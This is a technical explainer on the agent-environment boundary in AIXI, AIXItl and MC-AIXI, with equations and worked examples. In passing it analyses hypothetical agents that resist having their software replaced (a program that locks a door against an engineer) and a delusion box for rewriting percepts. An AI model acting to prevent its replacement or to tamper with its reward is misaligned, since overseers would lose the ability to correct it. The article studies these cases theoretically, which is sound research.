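# The agent-environment boundary in AIXItl and MC-AIXI

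## AIXI and the boundary it assumes

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the agent's beliefs about the world. AIXI describes what the best possible agent would do if it had unlimited computing power and knew nothing about its surroundings except that some program could generate them. No computer can evaluate its one-line definition exactly, so researchers use AIXI as an ideal to measure other agents against and as a starting point for algorithms that do run. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers and at each step follows the one with the highest proven expected reward. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation that learns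 with a compact statistical model called a context tree and plans by random simulation.

All three agents are modeled as separate from the world, with only actions going out and percepts coming in. This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. This picture is about right for a game but false for a computer, which is made of the same matter as everything else, runs on the same electricity and breaks when someone drops it. The harm this causes depends on which part of the picture fails, and the parts are easiest to see in the mathematics.

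### The cycle of actions and percepts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. In cycle $k$ the agent writes an action $a_k$. The environment reads it and writes a percept $e_k$, which the agent reads before cycle $k+1$ begins. A percept consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history.

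Each machine also has a private tape for its computations. Hutter calls these "mutually inaccessible work tapes", and this separation makes up most of the Cartesian boundary. The environment can neither read the agent's work tape nor write on it. The boundary also depends on the machines taking turns. Neither can read a symbol before the other has written it, so the environment does not change while the agent decides, however long that takes.

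Up to this point the agent and the environment are interchangeable machines. Reward distinguishes them, because the agent's task is to maximise the sum of the rewards it reads, while the environment has no task. Hutter's practical reason for this asymmetry is that people will eventually play the part of the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round.

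### Weighting programs by length

The agent does not know which program runs its environment, so it needs a way to spread its belief over the candidates. Hutter took one from the general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Each program's weight is the chance of producing it by feeding fair coin flips to a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program). For a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits, that chance is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. This builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, while every program that fits the data keeps some weight.

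For an agent that acts, the candidate programs take its actions as input and produce percepts as output. Adding up the weights of all programs that would have produced a given sequence of percepts gives the universal mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, $e_{1:t}$ is short for the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$, and the double bar separates the percepts, which the programs predict, from the actions, which they receive as input.

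Some programs halt, or loop forever without writing another percept, so the mixture is a semimeasure, a probability-like function that allows for sequences that stop. A semimeasure $\nu$ gives the empty sequence a value of at most 1 and satisfies $\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$ for every finite sequence $x$, where $a$ ranges over the possible next symbols. A probability measure has equality in both places. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) interpret the difference $\nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa)$ as the probability that the sequence stops at $x$.

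Solomonoff proved that if a computable source $\mu$ generates the data, the expected squared error of such a mixture's predictions, summed over all time, stays below a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. The total is finite, so the errors tend to zero. Hutter extends the result to agents and remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof. The guarantee covers predictions along the history that actually happens. It does not ensure good decisions, and Hutter concedes that no active agent can have loss bounds like those of a passive predictor.

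### The equation

With the mixture in place, AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the universal mixture again, applied to a whole possible lifetime of $m$ cycles, some past and some imagined. A program that contradicts the percepts received so far fails the condition under the sum and drops out, which is how AIXI does all its learning. The square brackets contain the total reward from the current cycle $k$ through the final cycle $m$, a planning horizon of $m-k+1$ cycles.

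The alternating sums and maximums at the front of the formula represent planning. Each sum averages over the percepts the agent might receive, and each "max" selects the best action given everything that would have happened by then. The order matters because a later action may depend on an earlier percept, but not the reverse. The "arg max" selects the action with the highest resulting value. Hutter notes that an agent with a horizon of one cycle would play chess terribly, because the reward for a game arrives only when the game ends.

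Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. They replace the fixed final cycle with a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less, which is a common variant. In both versions, AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that other agents may beat AIXI in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights.

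### An example with two programs

Suppose only two environment programs exist and the agent acts for two cycles. In each cycle, it takes action A or B and receives a reward of 0 or 1, with no observations. The short program is 3 bits long, so its weight is $2^{-3} = 1/8$. It gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. The long program is 5 bits long, so its weight is $2^{-5} = 1/32$. It gives a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B.

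Whatever the agent does first, the first reward reveals which program is running, so the second action always earns 1. The first choice therefore comes down to this:

| First action | Total reward if the short program runs (weight 4/32) | Total reward if the long program runs (weight 1/32) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 9/32 |
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6/32 |

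AIXI takes A. Dividing both sums by the total weight of 5/32 would give ordinary expected rewards of 1.8 and 1.2. The equation omits this division because it would not change which action AIXI chooses.

If the reward is 0, the short program drops out of the sum because it predicted 1, and only the long one remains. In the second cycle A is worth 0 and B is worth 1/32, so AIXI switches to B. In the full theory, a single reward of 0 would rarely be enough to decide between A and B, because infinitely many other programs remain in the sum, including some that give a reward of 0 for the first A and 1 for every later one.

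The calculation gives both programs A as an input and tests only the reward they predict, not whether they can explain why the agent took A. Even if the agent had alternated between A and B for a hundred cycles, no program would have gained weight by predicting the pattern. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an environment in this theory gives the probabilities of percepts given the agent's actions, and is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. A hypothesis such as "this machine's circuits cause these actions" therefore cannot gain weight by explaining the actions.

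### The boundary in five parts

"The agent is separate from the world" bundles together several claims that can fail independently. It helps to name them.

1. *Fixed policy.* The same rule will choose all future actions. The later "max" signs express this, since they value each plan as if the maximiser will still be in charge at every step. In Wyeth and Hutter's words the policy is "not overwritten" by anything in the environment, although the actions it produces change as percepts arrive. An engineer who installs different software on Thursday makes the assumption false.
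2. *Actions only.* Nothing else about the agent affects the world. The environment program receives the list of actions and no further information about where they came from. A real computer also warms the room, and other people may be able to read its code.
3. *Percepts only.* The world cannot touch the agent's memory or reasoning. The equation uses the true history, complete and uncorrupted, and it computes every maximum without error. One faulty memory chip is enough to break this.
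4. *Reward as input.* What counts is the number received. The square bracket adds up the rewards as they appear on the tape. If the designer wanted a clean kitchen, cleanliness appears nowhere in the formula except through whatever process sets the number.
5. *Outside computation.* Thinking costs nothing in the world and is not part of it. The environment waits, and no battery runs down.

Hutter deliberately placed AIXI's computation outside the environment. He illustrates this choice with RSA, an encryption method whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is extremely slow, but a program that does so by brute force is short, and the weights depend only on program length. AIXI therefore needs very little experience to learn to decrypt RSA messages, and the enormous calculation takes no time in the model. Hutter regards this separation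 of learning speed from computing time as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. He also acknowledges in the same article that his examples are mainly "bodiless agents" such as predictors and gamblers.

Even ordinary systems can violate one of these assumptions while satisfying another. A chess program that plays against a clock violates little besides the outside-computation assumption, because its thinking uses up time in the game. A thermostat-sized controller with tamper-proof memory might satisfy the percepts-only assumption but violate the actions-only assumption, because its waste heat disturbs the temperature it measures. The best-known complaint about AIXI, the anvil problem, is that an agent which cannot represent its own destruction may destroy its hardware. This complaint draws on both the fixed-policy and percepts-only assumptions.

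AIXI does not assume that its percepts are truthful. The mixture includes programs in which the camera shows a recording, a prankster sets the reward, or everything is normal until cycle 5,000. In the theory, an observation is a string to predict, and it need not match any further fact. A delusion box, a device in the environment that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them, can therefore operate without violating any of the five assumptions.

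### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some probability, does not include AIXI itself. People often confuse this technical peculiarity with the five assumptions, but it is separate from them.

Uncomputable quantities differ in how well a program can approximate them. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise toward its true value, even if it can't tell how close they are. Limit computability is a weaker requirement, under which the estimates must still converge to the true value but may move both up and down. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class, which consists of all lower semicomputable environments.

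AIXI's choice of action is harder to compute than its beliefs. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with an infinite, discounted horizon is not even limit computable under one standard definition of value. One reason is that it is hard to establish that two actions are exactly equally good. The other is that this definition counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. An agent that uses a step-by-step definition instead, and accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, is limit computable. It is still uncomputable in the ordinary sense, as is the finite-lifetime version in the equation above. Leike and Hutter think limit computability matters because ordinary computers can approach a limit-computable ideal, and they argue that anything harder to compute would be useless as a guide to practical research.

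If an environment contains a second AIXI whose actions affect the first one's percepts, a program that predicted those percepts would have to compute what the second AIXI does, and no program can. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, such an environment lies outside the hypothesis class, so the proof that predictions converge no longer applies. Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude that AIXI cannot consider itself embedded in its environment, because its hypotheses cannot describe its own implementation.

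Even a computable agent can be missing from its own hypotheses, so uncomputability does not explain the problem. The agent in the two-program example can be computed with pencil and paper, yet neither program contains anything that weighs up programs. Suppose someone adds a third program that contains a copy of the agent, such as a game that gives a reward of 1 for matching the copy's move. The new program has weight, so it can change what the agent chooses, and the copy may then match the old agent instead of the new one. Updating the copy can change the agent's choices again. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop, known as the grain-of-truth problem, for two players who model each other. Kim and Lee find it in a different universal agent, which predicts its own future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. Its predictor must already include the rewards that follow from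 a policy that depends on the predictor.

Some uncomputable agents also escape the loop. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that is limit computable and still contains versions of its own Bayes-optimal strategies (the best responses to beliefs over that same class). Whether an agent escapes depends on whether it is harder to compute than its hypotheses, however hard those are to compute. But escaping the loop does not remove the Cartesian boundary, because an agent can believe in worlds full of agents exactly like itself and still treat its own actions as inputs from outside. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents "decoupled".

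### Embedded agents

An embedded agent is an agent whose computation is part of the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, is uncertain only about which one he is playing, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. The paper uses AIXI as a mathematical model of Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it, and her own decision is part of the world she is reasoning about.

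Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an agent like Emmy: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of the environment. They warn that these features are entangled and do not divide the subject neatly. The features therefore match the five assumptions only loosely. An agent without well-defined channels violates "actions only" and "percepts only". Self-improvement violates "fixed policy", and being made of parts like those of the environment violates "outside computation".

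Emmy's small size corresponds to none of the five. It matters instead for the hypothesis class, because learning by elimination, as in the two-program example, works only if the true program is on the list from the start. Reward as input corresponds to none of the four marks, because an agent could be embedded in every respect and still care only about the number it receives.

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still listed AIXI's inability to model itself as part of its environment among the theory's shortcomings, alongside the difficulty of turning the theory into practical algorithms. For AIXI itself, the first shortcoming is only theoretical, because no machine will ever run it. But AIXItl and MC-AIXI are ordinary programs, and a machine running either would be part of its environment, like Emmy, while treating that environment as separate from itself, like Alexei.

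## How AIXItl keeps the boundary under time and length limits

Hutter's 2003 article describes two ways to limit AIXI's computation, which critics often confuse. The bounded mixture restricts which environments the agent considers. AIXItl restricts which policies the agent can follow and evaluates them against the full universal mixture ξ. People who describe AIXItl as an agent that rules out any universe longer than $l$ bits are describing the bounded mixture. Both constructions keep the Cartesian boundary, but it is harder to find in AIXItl because the algorithm has no explicit model of the world.

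### The bounded mixture

Hutter begins by shortening the list of environments. The bounded mixture keeps AIXI's weights but includes only those environments $\rho$ with a description of at most $l$ bits and a computation time of at most $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}) \;=\; \sum_{\rho:\;\ell(\rho)\le l,\;\,t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})$$

The agent then plans as AIXI does, with $\xi^{tl}$ in place of ξ, and $\xi^{tl}$ approaches ξ as both limits grow. Hutter thinks the restricted class is worth studying because many prediction and classification problems have environments that a computer can simulate quickly. He gives clever opponents in strategic games and the chemistry of biomolecules as examples of environments that may not fit this class.

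AIXItl makes all five assumptions in the same places as before. It changes only the condition under the last sum in AIXI's equation. The new condition removes some environments and adds none, and every environment that remains still receives the agent's actions as input from outside.

Both the number of environments and planning contribute to the computation time. With $|A|$ possible actions, $|E|$ possible percepts and a planning horizon of $h$ cycles, one decision takes on the order of $|A|^h\,|E|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$ steps. For two actions, two percepts, a horizon of ten and $l = 20$, that is $2^{40} \cdot t$, or about a trillion times $t$.

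Hutter criticizes this agent harshly. In chess, it outperforms any program that spends time $t$ examining every line of play, but this means little because such a program plays very badly if $t$ is reasonable. He also doubts that any interesting AI system restarts its calculations in every cycle, as the systems in this comparison do.

### Policies that output a claim

AIXItl has no planner and instead selects among programs. If some program of at most $l$ bits behaves intelligently and needs at most $t$ steps per cycle, an algorithm that runs every program within those limits and follows the best one will do as well, even if nobody knows which program that is. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter compared this idea to typing monkeys, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. He wrote that the difficult part is selecting the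 best output in limited time.

Hutter requires each policy program $p$ to output an action and a number $w_k^p$ in every cycle $k$. This number, the claimed reward, is an estimate of the reward that $p$ will collect from cycle $k$ to the final cycle $m$. If AIXItl followed the highest claim without checking it, a program that printed an enormous number in every cycle would always be chosen. Hutter therefore admits only programs for which there is a mathematical proof that the claims are never too high.

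"Too high" needs a standard, and the standard is the program's expected reward under ξ. Write $h_{<k}$ for the history before cycle $k$. The value of $p$ is then

$$V_{\xi}^{p}(h_{<k}) \;=\; \sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]_{p,q}$$

Here $q$ ranges over environment programs of every length and running time. The bracket contains the rewards that follow when $p$ supplies every action from cycle $k$ onwards and $q$ supplies every percept. Hutter calls $p$ a valid approximation, written VA(p), if its claim never exceeds this value:

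$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\;\equiv\;\text{for every } k \text{ and every } h_{<k}:\quad w_k^p(h_{<k})\;\le\;V_{\xi}^{p}(h_{<k})$$

A claim may be too low by any amount, so if rewards are never negative, a claim of 0 is always valid. This one-sided test suits ξ because the best achievable value under ξ is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approach it from below. Hutter uses this to show that the test does not exclude good programs in principle. For each $i$, a program can stop calculating the best value after $i$ steps and output its current estimate with the corresponding action. These programs are provably valid, and their claims approach the best value as $i$ grows.

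The earlier example with two environment programs shows how the test works. A policy program that starts with action A and then adapts to the first reward has a value of 9/32, so it may output any claim up to 9/32. If it calculates only the rewards from the shorter environment program, it can justify a claim of 8/32. A policy program that starts with B and then adapts can justify at most 6/32. If the A program has time to calculate only its first reward under the shorter environment program, it can justify a claim of only 4/32. If the B program then claims the full 6/32, AIXItl takes B, although A is better and AIXI would take it.

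### The nine steps

The algorithm limits the length of a policy program to $l$, its computation time per cycle to $t$, and the length of the proofs to $l_P$. It runs its first four steps once, before the agent receives its first percept.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and read each one as a proof in a fixed system of logic. Keep every program $p$ for which one of the strings proves VA(p).
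2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program fails to produce its output within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim to 0 and substitute an arbitrary action.
4. Set the cycle number $k$ to 1.
5. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far, and send their outputs to an auxiliary tape.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Send that program's action to the environment.
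8. Read the percept that comes back.
9. Increase $k$ by one and return to step 5.

In step 5 each program continues its own calculation from the previous cycle. It also reads the actions that AIXItl took, which may differ from the ones the program proposed. Hutter includes these actions because a program that loses for ten cycles may be the best one in the eleventh. Every policy program must therefore handle off-policy histories, containing actions its own rule would not have chosen.

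No step of the algorithm stores or updates a belief distribution. The universal mixture appears only in the definition of VA(p), the property that the proofs in step 1 establish. Any learning happens inside the policy programs, and the set of programs stays fixed after step 3.

### Theorem 14 and its costs

Hutter's optimality result, Theorem 14, is that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program $p$ that has at most $l$ bits, needs at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(p) of at most $l_P$ bits. Hutter defines the quoted phrase to mean that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as $p$'s in every cycle and after every history.

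Stated this way, the theorem is nearly obvious, because step 6 takes the largest claim, which is at least as large as each of the others. The theorem ranks agents by the reward they can justify in advance, and it implies nothing directly about the reward they go on to collect.

The costs are these:

- Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps.
- The set-up takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, because there are $2^{l_P}$ strings to check and each check takes about $l_P^2$ steps.
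- The length of AIXItl's own code grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$.

A length limit of $l = 20$ bits allows about a million programs. If each runs for a million steps per cycle, a computer that performs a billion steps per second needs about 17 minutes for one action, ignoring constant factors. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. For programs of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the factor $2^l$ has 302 digits.

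The set-up takes even longer. Hutter points out that $l_P$ is typically much larger than $l$, since a proof about a program has to contain the program. With $l_P = 40$ the same computer would finish in about three weeks, but 40 bits leave almost no room for a proof about a 20-bit program. With $l_P = 100$, which is still very short for a proof, the set-up takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ years, roughly 30 million times the age of the universe. Hutter later found a way to remove the factor $2^l$ from the running time, but it makes the fixed amount of computation even larger.

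By contrast, AIXItl's code is very short because it describes a search without containing any of the results. It needs only a fixed set of instructions and the three limits. For $l = 20$, $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $l_P = 100$, the logarithm of their product is about 31 bits. A machine running the code would still have to store the unfinished work of up to a million programs.

### Where the five assumptions sit

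| Assumption | Its place in AIXItl |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy | The value formula lets $p$ choose every action until cycle $m$. Steps 5 to 9 repeat with the same set of programs. |
| Actions only | Environment programs receive actions and nothing else. Step 5 keeps all other output on an auxiliary tape. |
| Percepts only | Step 8 is the only point at which the world affects the agent. The programs' stored work stays intact between cycles. |
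| Reward as input | The value formula adds up the rewards contained in the percepts. |
| Outside computation | The environment waits between step 8 and the next step 7. The value formula charges nothing for computation. |

The last of these assumptions still holds under the time limit. The limit restricts how many steps a program may take, but the world does not change until AIXItl has finished. A program that answers at once and a program that uses all $t$ steps have the same value if they choose the same actions. The value formula includes neither the 17 minutes per action in the example above nor the set-up time. Hutter acknowledges this when he returns to his example of RSA encryption. He writes that with enough set-up time, even AIXItl could in theory find the prime factors once and for all, though no practical amount of time would suffice.

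On a real machine, the auxiliary tape in step 5 is ordinary memory. In each cycle it holds up to a million proposed actions and claims, and the environment is supposed to receive only one of the actions. Anyone who can inspect the memory can see the rest. The Precommitment game, a thought experiment about an agent whose code another party can read, relies on this possibility.

The assumption about percepts is more fragile in AIXItl than in AIXI's equation, which works out each decision from the history alone. AIXItl also relies on calculations that its programs have carried over from earlier cycles. If a memory fault changes one program's claim from 3 to 3,000, the proof of validity no longer applies, because it was about the undamaged program, and step 1 never runs again. Step 6 then selects the damaged program because it takes the highest claim, even out of a million. A fault that lowers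 a claim usually does little harm, since another program can take over.

Hutter mentions an alternative in which each program checks its own claim every cycle and outputs 0 when it cannot justify more. This would catch some faults, but the check would run on the same memory.

### A program that models its own machine

A policy program may contain a detailed model of the computer it runs on, including the power supply and the people who maintain it. Step 1 requires a proof about the program's claims but doesn't restrict how the program chooses its actions. AIXItl might therefore seem able to escape the boundary by finding and following such a program.

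The problem is how AIXItl would compare that program with the others. Suppose an engineer will replace the agent's software after the first cycle unless the agent spends that cycle locking the door. Leaving the door unlocked earns 1 point immediately. Good actions in later cycles earn 10 points in total, but the replacement software would earn none. Suppose also that nearly all the weight in ξ lies on an environment program that rewards any good actions it receives as input.

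One policy program, Careful, models the engineer and locks the door. Another, Careless, takes the point and would then continue with the same good actions as Careful. Leaving out the environment's weight, which is the same for both programs, Careful's value is 0 + 10 = 10 and Careless's is 1 + 10 = 11. Careless is credited with the later 10 points because the formula feeds its actions to the environment in every later cycle, including those in which the real machine would be running the engineer's software. If both programs come with proofs of their full value, AIXItl follows Careless and collects 1 point.

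Careful's model of the engineer is correct, but it gives Careful no advantage in step 6, because a claim above 10 would be invalid and no step lets one program lower another's claim. The boundary therefore comes from the standard that AIXItl applies to all policy programs, however they reason. That standard assumes that a program's outputs always reach the environment as actions.

The result depends on which environment program has the most weight. The mixture also contains environments that ignore the agent's actions after the engineer's visit, and if one of those dominated, Careless's value would fall to 1. The dispute over the anvil problem is partly about whether an agent could learn this in time.

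### The next cycle may belong to another program

AIXItl makes a new selection in every cycle, so being selected in cycle $k$ gives $p$ control of only that cycle's action. The value formula, however, treats $p$ as if it will choose every action until cycle $m$. This assumption is wrong even on a perfectly reliable machine that no engineer touches.

Suppose program G opens a cupboard in the first cycle to collect 10 points from it in the second. G's claim in the first cycle is 10, which is valid. In the second cycle G would collect the 10 points, but within its time limit it can justify a claim of only 3. Program H would pick up a coin worth 4 points and has a claim of 4, so AIXItl switches to H and finishes with 4 points. G's first claim was correct for G's own actions but overestimated what AIXItl would collect.

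Switching between programs can cause a loss because validity allows a program to claim less than its true value, by different amounts in different cycles. If every claim equalled the true value, AIXItl would leave a program only for one at least as good. Step 3 can cause a similar loss because the proof of validity applies to the program as written, without a timer. A claim in the first cycle may therefore depend on a calculation in the second that the timer will cut off.

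Hutter describes a similar problem in his list of limitations. A program may steer the environment into a situation that suits only itself, so that another program can't take over. He compares this to chess, where continuing another player's game is usually very difficult. He expects switching programs to work best between loosely connected episodes, such as separate games, and thinks there is probably no problem when the episodes are independent.

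The term "agent" could refer to more than one part of AIXItl. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses an AIXI approximation whose hardware heats up, and remarks that the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the approximation. In AIXItl, one could draw it around a single policy program. The selection step is then part of the program's surroundings and regularly overrules it. The program can detect this from the history, but its value is based on the assumption that it will never be overruled again. One could instead draw the boundary around the whole loop of steps 5 to 9, which makes switching between programs internal to the agent, but no step calculates the value of the whole loop.

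### How close AIXItl comes to AIXI

Hutter describes two more limitations. Some valid programs may have no proof of validity, or only one longer than $l_P$ bits, and step 1 excludes them. Others may choose good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify claiming a high value. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated program could find good actions without any process of justification, but he concedes that its reasons might not translate into an estimate of value under ξ. Careful is such a program. It locks the door because its own computation would otherwise stop, and the value formula has no term for that.

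These gaps make it misleading to think of AIXItl as AIXI with less computing power. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which introduced MC-AIXI, describes its approach as "a direct approximation of AIXI". AIXItl is not direct in this sense, because it does not estimate the universal mixture and then plan with the estimate. It is connected to AIXI by the upper limit that ξ places on the programs' claims, and a program can stay within that limit while behaving nothing like AIXI.

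Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ all grow without limit. The qualification is sensible because Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable. For any fixed limits, Theorem 14 does not establish how often AIXItl chooses the same action as AIXI. Anyone who finds a flaw in AIXItl must therefore argue separately that MC-AIXI shares it, because MC-AIXI, unlike AIXItl, learns a model of its environment and plans with it.

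## How MC-AIXI builds the boundary into its model and planner

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver, describes the agent MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's universal mixture with a mixture of small statistical models, and AIXI's alternating sums and maximums with random simulation.

Both halves of the agent rely on the same definition of an environment. As in AIXI, an environment $\rho$ takes actions as inputs and gives the probabilities of percepts. Here it must also satisfy

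$$\rho(e_{<n}\,\|\,a_{<n}) \;=\; \sum_{e_n}\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})$$

Under this condition, an action can't change the probability of earlier percepts. Because the condition is an equality, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to exactly one, so some percept always arrives.

### Predicting percepts with suffix trees

MC-AIXI writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each percept bit by bit. Its basic model is a prediction suffix tree, which predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. MC-AIXI starts at the top of the tree, reads the string backwards and follows the branch for each bit until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In an example from the paper, the string 1110 leads to a leaf with a probability of 0.3 after only its last two bits are read, so the two older 1s don't affect the prediction.

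The agent learns the leaf probabilities by counting. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its estimate that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

An empty leaf therefore starts at 1/2, and a single 1 moves it to 3/4.

The agent doesn't know which tree to use. A deep tree can capture long patterns but needs more data, because it spreads its counts over more leaves. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, avoids the choice by averaging over every tree up to a maximum depth $D$. Each tree has weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape, so simple trees weigh more, as short programs do in AIXI. There are 26 possible trees of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less. Summing over them one by one would soon be hopeless, but the method stores all of them in a single structure, the context tree, and computes the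 probability at each node $n$ from the two nodes below it:

$$P_w^{n} \;=\; \tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{kt}}^{n} \;+\; \tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first term uses the node's counts and ignores older bits, while the second takes one more past bit into account. Nodes at the deepest level use only their counts. The root's value equals the weighted sum over all trees, and updating it for a new bit takes time proportional to $D$.

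Veness and his co-authors changed one step of this method for an agent that acts. When the agent takes an action, the model adds the action's bits to the history but does not update the counts. When a percept arrives, the model predicts each bit before adding it to the counts. Veness et al. summarize this rule as "we only ever condition on actions". The final version of the agent uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, so that a bit of the reward and a bit of the camera image do not share counts. The tree for bit $i$ uses the previous $D+i-1$ bits as context, so every tree covers the same stretch of earlier history.

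*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) warns that methods which do not distinguish actions from observations run into "the self-delusion problem". Suppose a model has learned from experts who always open the door with gold behind it. If an agent then opens the left door at random and the model counts this action as data, the model will conclude that the gold is on the left. Treating actions only as context prevents this mistake, but the model then cannot learn where the actions come from.

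### Planning by simulation

Calculating the best action exactly would mean considering every combination of actions and percepts up to the planning horizon $m$. For the paper's version of Pac-Man, with 2 action bits and 24 percept bits per cycle, a horizon of four cycles gives $2^{104}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{31}$. The planner, ρUCT, instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures. It builds a search tree whose nodes are possible histories, starting from the current one. This search tree is separate from the context trees, which supply its percepts. Each simulation of a future has four phases.

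1. *Selection.* The planner moves down the search tree. Where it must choose an action, it tries any untried action first. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest score,
$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$
Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward found so far after taking action $a$ in history $h$, $T$ counts visits, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first term favours actions that have done well and the second favours actions with few visits. After each action, the planner draws a percept at random from the context-tree model.
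2. *Expansion.* When the simulation reaches a future that is not yet in the search tree, the planner adds a node for it.
3. *Playout.* From the new node the planner takes random actions, with percepts from the model, until the simulation is $m$ cycles long.
4. *Back-up.* The planner adds up the rewards and updates the average and the visit count of every node it passed through.

When time runs out, the planner recommends the action with the highest average. The averages converge to the exact values as the number of simulations grows. During each simulation, the context trees learn from the simulated percepts, because a future version of the agent would have learned from them. The planner reverses these updates before the next simulation starts.

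### One decision, step by step

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and each percept is a single reward bit. The agent has taken action 1 twice, receiving reward 1 each time, and then action 0 twice, receiving reward 0 each time. Its history is 11 11 00 00, with the action first in each pair. Let $D=1$, so a tree can use only the bit just before the reward, which is the action.

Only two trees are possible. One has no branches and ignores the action, and the other has a branch for each action. Both start with a weight of 1/2. The plain tree gives the four rewards a probability of 3/128 and the branching tree gives them 18/128, so the branching tree now holds 6/7 of the weight. The mixture predicts the next reward as follows:

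| Next action | Plain tree (weight 1/7) | Branching tree (weight 6/7) | Probability of a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 11/14, about 0.79 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/14, about 0.21 |

The four action bits only determined which counts each reward went into. None of the fractions includes a probability that the agent would take a particular action. If someone had chosen the actions by tossing a coin and the same eight bits had resulted, the trees and their weights would be identical.

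With a planning horizon of two cycles, the planner starts a new search with one random playout. In a typical simulation after that, neither action has been tried, so the planner picks one at random, say action 1, and appends its bit to the simulated history. The model assigns a probability of 0.79 to a reward of 1, and the random draw produces a 1. The planner adds a node for this future, and the model updates its counts as if the reward were real. A playout covers the remaining cycle. The planner picks action 0 at random, the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to a reward of 1, and the draw produces a 0. The total reward of 1 becomes the first average for action 1. With more simulations, the averages approach 1.57 for action 1 and 1.00 for action 0, so the agent takes action 1.

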